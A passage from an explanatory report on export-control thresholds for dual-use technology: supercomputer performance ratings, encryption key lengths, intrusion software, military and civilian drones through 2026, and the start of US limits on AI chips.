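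But clusters did not replace every supercomputer. They suit jobs that split into independent pieces, such as running the same simulation with a thousand different settings. They do worse when each piece constantly needs results from the others, because a network is much slower than a single machine's internal connections. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Government agencies disagreed about how much these limitations mattered. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine, while the State Department told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible. The Defense Department's analysis suggests that the limit still hindered some weapons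 work, but it does not justify a rule meant to deny computing power in general.

MTOPS could not distinguish between the two kinds of job. The rating depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and took little account of how fast a machine fetches data from memory or passes it between processors. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 found that a computer's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

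The officials who raised the limits also stopped weighing military uses, which was half of the test. The law required the President to consider every significant military use of computers up to a proposed new limit. For the limit of 28,000, an earlier study for the government had identified 172 such uses, but GAO found only 22 in the President's report. The increase to 190,000 rested on a prediction that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten that May and reported in *Export Controls* (2002) that only Unisys was making one. Defense officials said the 190,000 limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

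Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which a hostile country secretly acquired and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War, and they judged the export controls effective beyond reasonable expectations. There were still reasons for the controls in the 1990s. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, especially under a ban on nuclear tests, because China had test data to use in its simulations. A country building its first simple bomb needed only personal computers. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) still considered the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". The three were finding it hard to name uses that were vital, within an adversary's reach and impossible on machines anyone could buy.

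The commercial cost of the controls had also shrunk. McLoughlin and Fergusson put American exports of computers and components to China in 2004 at $780 million, 3% of all such exports. Licence applications for China that year covered only $35 million. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls, but the law required him to keep them, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

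In December 2005 the Wassenaar states replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. This is the number of trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations a machine can perform per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, the type found in purpose-built supercomputers, or by 0.3 for other processors. A machine with a peak of one teraflop scores 0.9 if it uses vector processors and 0.3 if it does not. The American limit in 2006 was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence. The new measure focused on the machines that were hardest to imitate with a cluster, but it did not address clusters themselves. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the administration had again not supplied all the analysis the law required.

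In January 2003 the United States dropped its speed limit on ordinary microprocessors for most destinations and instead required a licence if the chips were for military use or military users in countries such as China and Russia. It reintroduced speed limits on individual chips in 2022, this time for AI.

### Encryption keys of 40 and 56 bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

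Strong encryption stops American intelligence agencies from reading foreign messages. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the export controls were meant to delay its spread and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials told the council that they expected to lose access in the long run anyway, so the policy could succeed on its own terms by delaying that loss.

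Until late 1996 the United States treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved control of civilian products to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a feature that lets the authorities obtain a user's key. Companies could export products that already had key recovery regardless of key length.

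Outsiders soon showed how little protection the permitted keys gave. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days on about 120 workstations to find the 40-bit key that the export version of Netscape's web browser had used for one session. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 machines. That June, after several months, thousands of volunteers who had pooled their computers over the internet found a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher. Pooling computers this way works like a cluster, and it suits key search because each computer can try its share of the keys without communicating with the others.

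In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching a quarter of the possibilities. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take.

| Key length | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second |
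|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | about 120 billion billion years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possibilities. A government with a hundred such machines could try every 64-bit key in about 24 days, but no realistic budget would make the search in the last row practical. Moving from 56 to 128 bits costs the seller almost nothing.

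Unlike a computer just under the MTOPS limit, which was still a good computer, an encryption product within the 40-bit limit could not keep its owner's data secure. The limit left foreign banks and ordinary internet users exposed to anyone with a few hundred workstations, not just to American intelligence. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

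### Foreign products, printed code and the relaxation of 2000

Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104, and other producers included Estonia, Mexico and Iran. At least 167 of the products used algorithms stronger than DES. They judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

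Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and the researchers took most of their new information from search engines and company websites. The Commerce Department and the National Security Agency had warned in 1996 that a product may use a strong algorithm badly. The count of 167 therefore covers products that offered strong encryption, and some of them may not have delivered it. Even if a large share were discounted, dozens would remain across many countries, enough for a determined buyer.

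American companies also lost business that had little to do with encryption because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Brokat won half of the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue. Other foreign firms advertised that American products meant red tape and weak keys.

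Programmers could also get around the controls legally by printing their code in books, which did not need the export licence required for software on a disk. In 1995 MIT Press published the source code of PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail that the American Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. The book used a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code for a new version and shipped the volumes to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

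The book exemption was awkward to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to put his encryption code online, sued, arguing that code is speech. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 but later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes such challenges to both the munitions rules and the Commerce Department's rules.

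The administration announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect the following January. After a single technical review, companies could sell products with any key length to any private customer outside seven embargoed countries. They could ship if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete request. Anyone could post open source encryption code online after e-mailing the bureau the code's web address. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still required a licence. In October 2000 the United States dropped that requirement for the European Union and several other partners.

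The 56-bit threshold is still on the control lists. Wassenaar's entry covers encryption with symmetric keys longer than that, which includes nearly all encryption in use, but exemptions release most of it. The policy now serves only its second purpose, which is to let the American government learn through reviews and reports what companies are selling, and refuse a sale to a foreign ministry.

The limits probably kept strong encryption out of the standard browsers and office software that most foreigners used in the 1990s. That delay would have let intelligence agencies read foreign communications easily for several more years, though how much they learned remains secret. The controls did less against careful targets, who could use PGP or the foreign products on Hoffman's list.

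### Hacking software: a control without a number

By 2012 several European companies were selling governments software that secretly takes over phones and computers. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had sent Bahraini activists FinFisher, made by the British-German firm Gamma. It also traced attacks on a dissident in the United Arab Emirates to software from Hacking Team, a company in Milan. Britain proposed an export control on such software, and the Wassenaar states adopted it in December 2013.

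Spyware has no range or key length to measure, so the drafters defined it by what it does. "Intrusion software" is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat the protective measures of a computer or networked device. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal course of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

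The drafters foresaw some of this danger and did not control intrusion software itself, since anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone would have become an exporter. The entry covered the products used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. It excluded debuggers and several other common tools. It set no numerical limit, so a maker could not avoid control by lowering a specification, as the maker of an export missile can.

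But people who defend computers do much the same things as people who attack them. Penetration testers break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points, and their commercial tools generate and deliver attacks that evade antivirus software. Someone who discovers a flaw in a product often writes a working attack to prove it and sends the attack to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. Incident responders, who deal with break-ins, exchange samples and detailed explanations of the attacker's code with colleagues abroad, often within hours. Regulators had the same difficulty separating defence from attack when they began to test AI models for hacking ability.

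The exemption for published information made matters worse, because a researcher could post an attack on a public website without a licence but might need one to report it privately to a foreign manufacturer. Security researchers generally prefer to report privately, because it gives the manufacturer time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it.

The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014 without much protest. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a stricter American version, which would have required a licence for every country except Canada. It also included a presumption of denial for products with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office as an export, so a security company with international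 staff could have needed licences for internal discussions.

BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. That September, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate new flaws for prizes, because the results were difficult to handle under the Wassenaar controls. BIS never put its draft into force. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the entry itself. It also added security specialists to its delegation, including Katie Moussouris, who had set up Microsoft's first programme to reward people for reporting flaws.

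In December 2017, the members changed the wording from "operation of, or communication with" intrusion software to "command and control". The new term describes an attacker directing software on someone else's machine and excludes many tools that merely interact with that software. The members also exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an incident, as well as ordinary software updaters, which alter programs on a device with its owner's permission.

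BIS published a new American rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send the controlled products to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, or most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. Exports to private buyers in the most sensitive of those countries also need a licence, except for reporting flaws, responding to incidents and supplying certain customers such as banks. Exporters may not use the exception if they know or have reason to know that the buyer will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

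The 2021 rule distinguishes uses of hacking software by whether the system's owner has given permission. This is a much better test than the one in the 2015 draft, because permission is the difference between a penetration test and an attack. But an exporter cannot establish permission by inspecting the software and has to ask the customer, who may lie. The revised control therefore depends on knowledge of the buyer almost as much as the end-use controls that lists are meant to supplement.

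The control-list entry for hacking software has given governments some power over the companies that prompted it. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked company files revealed customers such as Sudan and Ethiopia. German prosecutors searched FinFisher's offices in 2020 and later charged four managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. The withdrawal and the charges both depended on the list entry, which required a licence to export the software.

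A licence requirement restrains a company only if its government is willing to refuse one. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence in 2015, when the control was already in force. Israel, which is outside Wassenaar but follows its lists, licensed the foreign sales of NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was found on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in many countries. In November 2021 the United States put NSO and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its blacklist. This restricted their access to American technology, but Israel's defence ministry still decided whom they could sell to.

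## Drones, 2001 to 2026: one aircraft type with many lawful uses

Drones, unlike hacking software, have many measurable properties, and governments have set limits on their range, payload, speed, endurance, spray tanks and tolerance of wind. But a farmer, a rescue team and an artillery unit may all want the same aircraft. In February 2001 the US Air Force test-fired a missile from a Predator, until then a reconnaissance drone. By the end of the year armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan.

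### Large drones and the missile limit

The missile regime puts a drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km in the same category as a cruise missile, with the same strong presumption of export denial. C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* explains that officials saw early drones as a kind of cruise missile because of their active guidance. The likeness is real, since a cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft meant to fly one way and any drone can be used like that.

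The Predator's larger successor, the Reaper, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly about 1,850 km, far past both limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States sold drones of this class to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime. It refused to sell them to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and all three bought comparable aircraft from China. The UAE did get the Predator XP, an unarmed version designed for export. Satellite photographs described by the Center for Public Integrity (2018) showed Emirati Predators operating from a Saudi air base where Chinese CH-4 drones were also stationed.

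The table gives approximate published figures for the Reaper and some of its competitors.

| Aircraft | Country | Payload | Range or endurance | Some of the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | United States | 1,700 kg | 1,850 km | Britain, France, Italy |
| CH-4 | China | 345 kg | 3,500 km | Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia |
| Wing Loong I | China | 200 kg | 4,000 km | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
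| Wing Loong II | China | 480 kg | 20 hours | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, UAE |
| Bayraktar TB2 | Turkey | 150 kg | 27 hours | Azerbaijan, Qatar, Ukraine |
| Bayraktar Akinci | Turkey | 1,500 kg | 24 hours | Azerbaijan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia |

The Wing Loong II's payload is 20 kg under the limit, as is the export Iskander's warhead. The drone carries enough fuel to fly for most of a day, but at 200 km/h it would cover 300 km in an hour and a half. An owner could therefore replace most of the fuel with more weapons, if the wings and their mountings can bear the weight. As with the M-11, the advertised payload doesn't determine whether the aircraft belongs in Category I.

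The TB2's payload is well below the limit, but the limit had little to do with the drone's success, because a few small guided bombs are enough to destroy a tank. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used imported TB2s and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it) to destroy much of Armenia's armour and artillery, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Turkey, a member of the missile regime since 1997, could sell the TB2 after a case-by-case review. It has since sold the Akinci, whose payload is three times the limit.

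Congress ordered a study of the spread of large drones, and RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published it in June 2018 as *Assessment of the Proliferation of Certain Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*. RAND counted ten countries operating Category I drones and more than 15 operating near-Category I drones, which fall just short of the limits. It attributed the faster spread to China, Israel and the UAE, none of which are members of the regime. The UAE's government told the Congressional Research Service that it neither produced nor exported Category I drones.

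Analysts disagree about how much the American refusals achieved. CNAS, a Washington think tank, argues that they did not significantly slow the spread of drones, because buyers could go to China or Israel. RAND judged, according to Breaking Defense (2018), that the regime had limited the spread of large drones but that supply from non-members had "significantly eroded" its effect. RAND's view fits the evidence better, because thirty-one years after the regime began, only ten countries had the largest class, and the United States had supplied some of those itself. The refusals also left buyers with lower-quality drones, and by 2019 Jordan was trying to sell its CH-4s.

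Most military drones carried no weapons. The Center for the Study of the Drone (2020), at Bard College, could confirm armed drones in only 12 of the 95 countries with active military drone fleets. RAND thought the main danger of an adversary's large drones was surveillance, because a weaker country could use them to track American forces before a war. Surveillance needs endurance and a good camera, and a payload limit based on the weight of a nuclear warhead does little to restrict either.

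### The exemption for slower aircraft

From 2017 the United States tried to persuade the other members to add speed to the definition. A Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h and a typical jet-powered cruise missile at more than 800 km/h. According to C4ISRNET, American officials at one stage wanted to move aircraft slower than 650 km/h into Category II. They settled on 800 km/h.

The regime decides by consensus, and some members would not agree. In July 2020, after more than two years of talks, the Trump administration acted alone and announced that it would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II for licensing, even if they could carry 500 kg for 300 km. BIS's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) added the policy to the rules for civilian exports the following January, and the Biden administration kept it.

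BIS argued that "an inflexible approach" to the presumption of denial put American companies at a disadvantage in a market with a growing number of suppliers outside the regime. It described the slower aircraft as "widely used in intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance" and in commercial work unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. Officials would still presume denial if they thought a buyer wanted the aircraft to deliver such weapons. BIS expected only 20 more licence applications a year, because American companies made few civilian drones of that size. The State Department licenses most military drones, so most of the effect was on its licensing.

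Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, gave the fullest defence of the change in a paper on the New Paradigms Forum. He argued that a presumption of denial can by definition be rebutted, and that members had wrongly come to treat it as a ban. He also thought that refusing harmless sales gave the market to the suppliers who cared least about proliferation. He complained more broadly that even the wisest rules deteriorate over time if they rest on "fixed technological parameters", although his own remedy, the speed limit, was also a fixed parameter.

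Speed separates a Reaper from a Tomahawk cruise missile, but it doesn't reliably show whether an aircraft is meant to return. Iran's Shahed-136, which Russia has used against Ukraine since 2022, flies at roughly 185 km/h and explodes on its target. Its payload is too small for Category I, so the exemption doesn't affect it, but a larger aircraft of the same type would be slow enough to qualify for the exemption. The original American proposal excluded cruise missiles separately. The licensing note that BIS adopted in 2021 mentions range, payload and speed, and leaves officials to detect a dangerous purpose when they review the application.

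Critics worried most about the precedent. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who said the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Stohl also doubted that it would win sales, because China and Israel already dominated the relevant markets and demand was moving to smaller drones. Senator Bob Menendez objected that American companies would sell deadly weapons to governments that abuse human rights. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that if members relaxed the rules for drones because armies used them in conventional war, they could later make the same argument for ballistic and cruise missiles.

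The second Trump administration went further in September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it does those for manned fighter aircraft, case by case under its general policy on arms sales. It told Congress that controls "must keep pace with the speed and scope of technological developments". According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025), the change could open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official said the aim was to become the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

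The comparison with fighters answers China's old complaint about the regime's exemption for manned aircraft. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American air power think tank, had also argued for treating large drones as aircraft. A Reaper takes off from a runway, needs trained crews and spare parts, and is reusable. Its owner depends on the supplier for years, much as a fighter's owner does, while a missile buyer needs much less support. This dependence gives the supplier some influence over how the owner uses the drone.

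The case for regarding the Reaper as an aircraft is therefore good. The commercial case is weaker, because the buyers Washington refused have had a decade to build relationships with other suppliers. Van Diepen's objection also still stands. Washington changed its reading of a shared text without the other members' agreement, and Russia, also a member, can do the same.

### Thirty minutes and a gust of wind

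Small drones came under a separate entry on the Commerce Control List, for civilian drones that the operator could control beyond the range of unaided sight. Until January 2026, such a drone needed an export licence for nearly every country if it could stay up for an hour or more. One that could stay up for between 30 minutes and an hour needed a licence only if it was designed to take off and fly stably in gusts of at least 25 knots (46.3 km/h).

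Only unusual aircraft met these figures until batteries, motors and flight controllers improved. By 2026 the limits covered most commercially available drones, according to the law firm Steptoe. Some popular models still fell outside them, including the Mavic 3, a camera drone from the Chinese company DJI with an advertised flight time of 46 minutes and wind resistance of 12 metres per second (43 km/h). A drone with the same flight time and slightly higher wind resistance would have needed a licence for export from the United States.

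BIS made its first change in January 2026 with *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports*. Exporters could now send drones in the 30-to-60-minute class to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement without a licence. Previously, only exports to Australia, Canada and Britain had been exempt. The rule also made it easier to send long-range cargo drones and large crop sprayers to close partners, as long as the aircraft could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. BIS wrote that "capabilities that once provided a military advantage have become increasingly available to consumers".

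A second rule, effective on 13 August, dropped the wind test and raised the endurance limit to three hours. BIS had concluded that the older controls were ineffective because drones at those controls' limits were sold worldwide. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) adds that, in BIS's view, universities openly taught the knowledge needed to build a drone that flies for an hour or more, and hobbyists shared it online.

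| Civilian drone that can fly out of sight | Before 20 January 2026 | From 20 January | From 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Not in this entry | Not in this entry | In the entry, but no licence for most sales |
| 30 to 60 minutes, stable in 25-knot gusts | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most Wassenaar members | No licence for most sales |
| 1 to 3 hours | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | No licence for most sales |
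| 3 hours or more | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries | Licence for all but three countries |

BIS kept a separate missile-technology control on any drone with a range of 300 km or more, whatever it carries. An aircraft flying at 100 km/h reaches that limit and the new three-hour limit at the same time. A quadcopter flying at 60 km/h reaches the time limit first, after 180 km, while a fixed-wing drone flying at 150 km/h reaches the range limit first, after two hours. Under the old rule, the quadcopter needed a licence if it could fly 60 km, or 30 km if it was steady enough in wind. The new rule therefore at least tripled the distance a quadcopter can fly without needing a licence.

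Some drones remain under the stricter control regardless of how long they can fly, because they carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation instruments that are themselves on the control list. BIS did not want adversaries to obtain the instruments by buying "inexpensive, low-endurance drones that have high-performance, easily-removable payloads". Without this provision, a company could have attached a restricted camera to a cheap drone and shipped both without a licence.

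The August rule also added checks on the buyer. An exporter needs a licence to send even a short-endurance drone to a military user, or for a military use, in China, Iraq, Myanmar, Venezuela and several other countries. Sales to Russia, Iran and a few others need a licence regardless of the user. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that this made the rules stricter for drones that were not capable enough to be covered by the old entry. For example, the maker of a quadcopter that flies for 20 minutes used to face almost no controls, but now has to check whether a Chinese customer works for the military.

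BIS also distinguished between civilian and military designs. If a company modifies a drone for a military customer by "adding at least one feature or capability" that it would not include for civilian buyers, the company should consider whether the drone belongs under the stricter entry for military aircraft. The feature need not be significant. The test depends on how the manufacturer developed the product and has no numerical threshold. It does not work for modifications made by the buyer.

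The change in paperwork was probably modest, since BIS estimated that its January rule would reduce licence applications by 30 a year. China led the market for small drones, and Kroenig and Bayoumi (2024), in *A global strategy to secure UAS supply chains*, described its lead as near-insurmountable. On the day the August rule took effect, President Trump announced tariffs on imported drones. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) puts them at 100% for drones heavier than 25 kg or fitted with thermal imagers and 25% for most others. The government wanted American drone makers to sell more abroad and face less competition at home. Its finding that the old limits no longer protected anything suited that policy, but the evidence of foreign supply supports the finding.

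### Why no single property identifies a weapon

BIS says the civilian uses of drones include farming, deliveries, infrastructure inspection, emergency response and public safety. *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Fox, 2026) adds search and rescue and disaster relief. Surveyors also use drones to make maps. Each of these jobs requires some property that an army also values.

| Property | Civilian job that needs it | Military use of the same property |
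|---|---|---|
| Endurance | Mapping a forest in one flight | Watching a road for hours |
| Range | Delivering blood to a remote clinic | Reconnaissance or attack behind the front |
| Payload | Carrying cargo or fertiliser | Carrying explosives |
| Spray tank | Treating crops | Spreading a chemical agent |
| Stability in wind | Inspecting a power line or wind turbine | Filming a target or dropping a grenade on it |
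| Thermal camera | Finding a lost walker at night | Finding soldiers at night |
| Exact position | Surveying a building site | Giving coordinates to artillery |
| Release mechanism | Lowering a parcel or a life jacket | Dropping a bomb |

Changing the limit on any of these loosens or tightens controls for civilian and military users alike. For example, a survey company wants enough endurance to cover a large site without landing to change batteries, and a reconnaissance unit wants enough to keep a camera above a village for as long as possible. There is no natural limit that would satisfy the civilian but not the soldier. If anything, the soldier can accept less endurance, because an attack drone doesn't have to fly back.

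Wind tolerance was a worse criterion for control than endurance. A drone inspecting a high-voltage line from a few metres away needs to hold steady more than a soldier's drone flying 100 metres above a trench. The old rule therefore most heavily restricted drones made for careful work near structures. It also penalised a safety feature, since a drone that handles gusts badly is more likely to crash into people or objects.

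The missile regime also covers drones with a spray tank larger than 20 litres, because they could spread chemical or biological agents. Farmers want large tanks so they spend less time refilling, and DJI's Agras T40 crop sprayer holds 40 litres. Ten drones with 19-litre tanks would carry 190 litres in total, though each would be below the limit.

For biological agents, droplet size is a better measure than tank capacity, which is linked only to how much harm one aircraft could do. Very fine droplets stay in the air and travel deep into the lungs, while most farmers prefer coarser ones that land on the crop instead of drifting into the next field. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological technology, therefore controls certain sprayers that can produce droplets smaller than 50 micrometres at a high enough flow. This limit is imperfect because some civilian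 sprayers make fine mists and some chemical agents work as coarse drops.

Controlling drones by a combination of properties might help in a similar way. Few rescue teams need a drone with a long range, a heavy payload and a mechanism for diving into the ground. The stricter BIS entry for military designs relies on features of this kind, which have no civilian purpose. But a buyer can add many of them after delivery. A release mechanism for a camera drone consists of a small piece of plastic and a motor, and volunteers in Ukraine have made such mechanisms with 3D printers.

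### Civilian drones and parts in the war in Ukraine

By 2025 drones were "ubiquitous on the battlefield in Ukraine", according to Harvard's Belfer Center (2025). The Russian and Ukrainian armies both began with large numbers of civilian camera drones, especially DJI's Mavic series, and used them to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. DJI suspended sales in both countries in April 2022, but soldiers and volunteers kept buying the drones from shops and dealers elsewhere.

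Both sides then built attack drones from parts made for hobby racing. The pilot of a first-person-view drone wears goggles that show its camera feed, and steers it into a vehicle or a trench. A typical model carries a kilogram or two of explosive for perhaps 10 or 20 km. With that load it usually flies for less than half an hour, so one of the war's most numerous weapons would have been below the American endurance limit even before BIS raised it. A lower limit would not have helped much either, because manufacturers assemble the drones from motors, radios, batteries and carbon-fibre frames that anyone can order separately.

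Larger weapons also depend on ordinary parts. In January 2023 CNN reported on a Ukrainian intelligence assessment of one captured Shahed-136, an Iranian drone. The Ukrainians had removed 52 components, and 40 of them appeared to come from 13 American companies, although Iran had been under American sanctions for decades. The other 12 came from companies in Canada, China, Japan, Switzerland and Taiwan. The 52 components included microcontrollers, voltage regulators and a satellite navigation module, the kinds of parts that manufacturers put in cars, appliances and industrial machines.

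President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a much larger count in October 2025. He said the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in a single night contained 102,785 foreign-made components, about 100,700 of them in the 496 drones. That is an average of about 200 foreign parts per drone.

These numbers need some care because Ukraine has an interest in showing that sanctions are being evaded, and Zelensky's total counts the same cheap type of chip again for every drone that contains it. A maker's name on a chip doesn't show who sold it to Iran or Russia, or when, and some parts may be counterfeit. But investigators have repeatedly found Western electronics in the wrecks of many different weapons, so the general finding is secure. It is weaker evidence about whether a threshold failed, because most of these parts were never close to one, and some, such as voltage regulators, had no performance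 limit at all.

After 2022 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan responded by giving up thresholds for this purpose. They agreed on a common list of goods that Russia needed for its weapons, identified by customs code, which had grown to 50 codes by February 2024. A code covers a whole class of electronic parts regardless of performance, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control by making a slower chip. But this also puts a very large amount of ordinary trade under suspicion. The allies could accept that for one country at war, but they could hardly have applied the same approach to exports everywhere.

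### Ten aircraft with 50 kg each

The Shahed-136 can fly much further than 300 km and normally carries a warhead of about 50 kg, one tenth of the Category I payload threshold. Ten of them together carry about 500 kg. A single aircraft with that payload and range would be in Category I, but the ten separate ones are in Category II, and the regime has no rule that adds up their payloads.

For many targets, ten small warheads are better than one large one. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the charge. A 50 kg charge therefore reaches about 46% as far as a 500 kg charge and affects about 22% of the area. Ten 50 kg charges, spread out so that their areas don't overlap, affect about 2.2 times as much ground as the large charge.

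Several small aircraft are also harder to stop completely than one large one. If defenders have an 80% chance of shooting down each aircraft, independently of the others, an attacker who sends one carrying 500 kg of explosive fails 80% of the time, while an attacker who sends ten carrying 50 kg each fails completely only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Both attackers deliver 100 kg on average.

Several small aircraft cannot replace one large one against a target that needs a single big explosion, such as a deep bunker. They also cannot deliver a nuclear weapon by each carrying part of it, so the 500 kg limit still serves its original purpose. But an attacker can divide chemical or biological agents among aircraft as easily as explosives.

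### China's controls and the move towards the buyer

China makes most of the world's small drones, so its export controls matter more than American ones for this part of the market. In 2023 it announced controls on some drones and related equipment, citing national security (Reuters, *China to adjust drone export controls*, The News International). From that September, exporters needed licences for certain engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment. A temporary control also covered some consumer drones that could fly out of sight for 30 minutes or more, exceeded a weight limit and had further features such as a device for dropping loads. The Mavic 3, which weighs less than a kilogram, was too light to be covered.

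In September 2024 China ended the temporary control on consumer drones and adjusted the technical limits for some components. It also prohibited the export of any unlisted civilian drone if the exporter knew, or should have known, that the buyer would use it for military purposes. Two years later BIS similarly removed much of its endurance limit and added military end-user checks. Both governments had found that they could not define a dangerous small drone by its specifications.

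Like other end-use controls, these depend on what the exporter knows. A dealer who sells 20 drones to a farm supplier in a third country may not know where they will go next, and may prefer not to ask. Drones and parts have continued to reach both armies in Ukraine. Prosecutors can use a knowledge test to punish a company that has plainly ignored the evidence, but the test does little to stop sales through a chain of small resellers.

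China has also used its list to put pressure on the United States. On 5 August 2026 it ordered strict case-by-case review of all listed drones, components and technology going there and withdrew simplified licensing for these exports, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). When the US government announced its tariffs eight days later, it acknowledged that American manufacturers rely heavily on foreign motors, batteries and speed controllers. China can therefore delay production of American drones by controlling parts that have no military specification. The United States has no comparable leverage over Chinese drone makers, which limits what American thresholds on finished aircraft can achieve.

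RAND returned to the subject in February 2026 with a study of export controls for both AI and drones. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary, *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), the study argues that the United States no longer has a monopoly in either technology, and that controls that are too strict could weaken US industry and send partners to China. RAND recommended more money and technical staff for BIS, and suggested that regulators pay less attention to hardware that is available everywhere and more to specialised military training data, the recordings from which an AI system learns to fly or fight.

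Video that teaches a drone to recognise tanks and evade gunfire would be a better marker of purpose than a motor or a battery, because it has few civilian uses. But data is easy to copy, and the richest sources are outside American control. By December 2024 the Ukrainian system OCHI had gathered about two million hours of battlefield video from drone crews, and its founder was offering the footage for training AI.

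## AI chips, 2022 to 2026: products designed to fall under the limit

In October 2022, almost twenty years after dropping its speed limits on ordinary microprocessors, the United States set new ones for the chips that train and run AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best GPUs. BIS aimed the limits at China, and about a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip that fell just outside them.

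### Slower links between chips

A chip needed a licence only if it met two limits. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, 3A090, set both limits and took effect on 21 October, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

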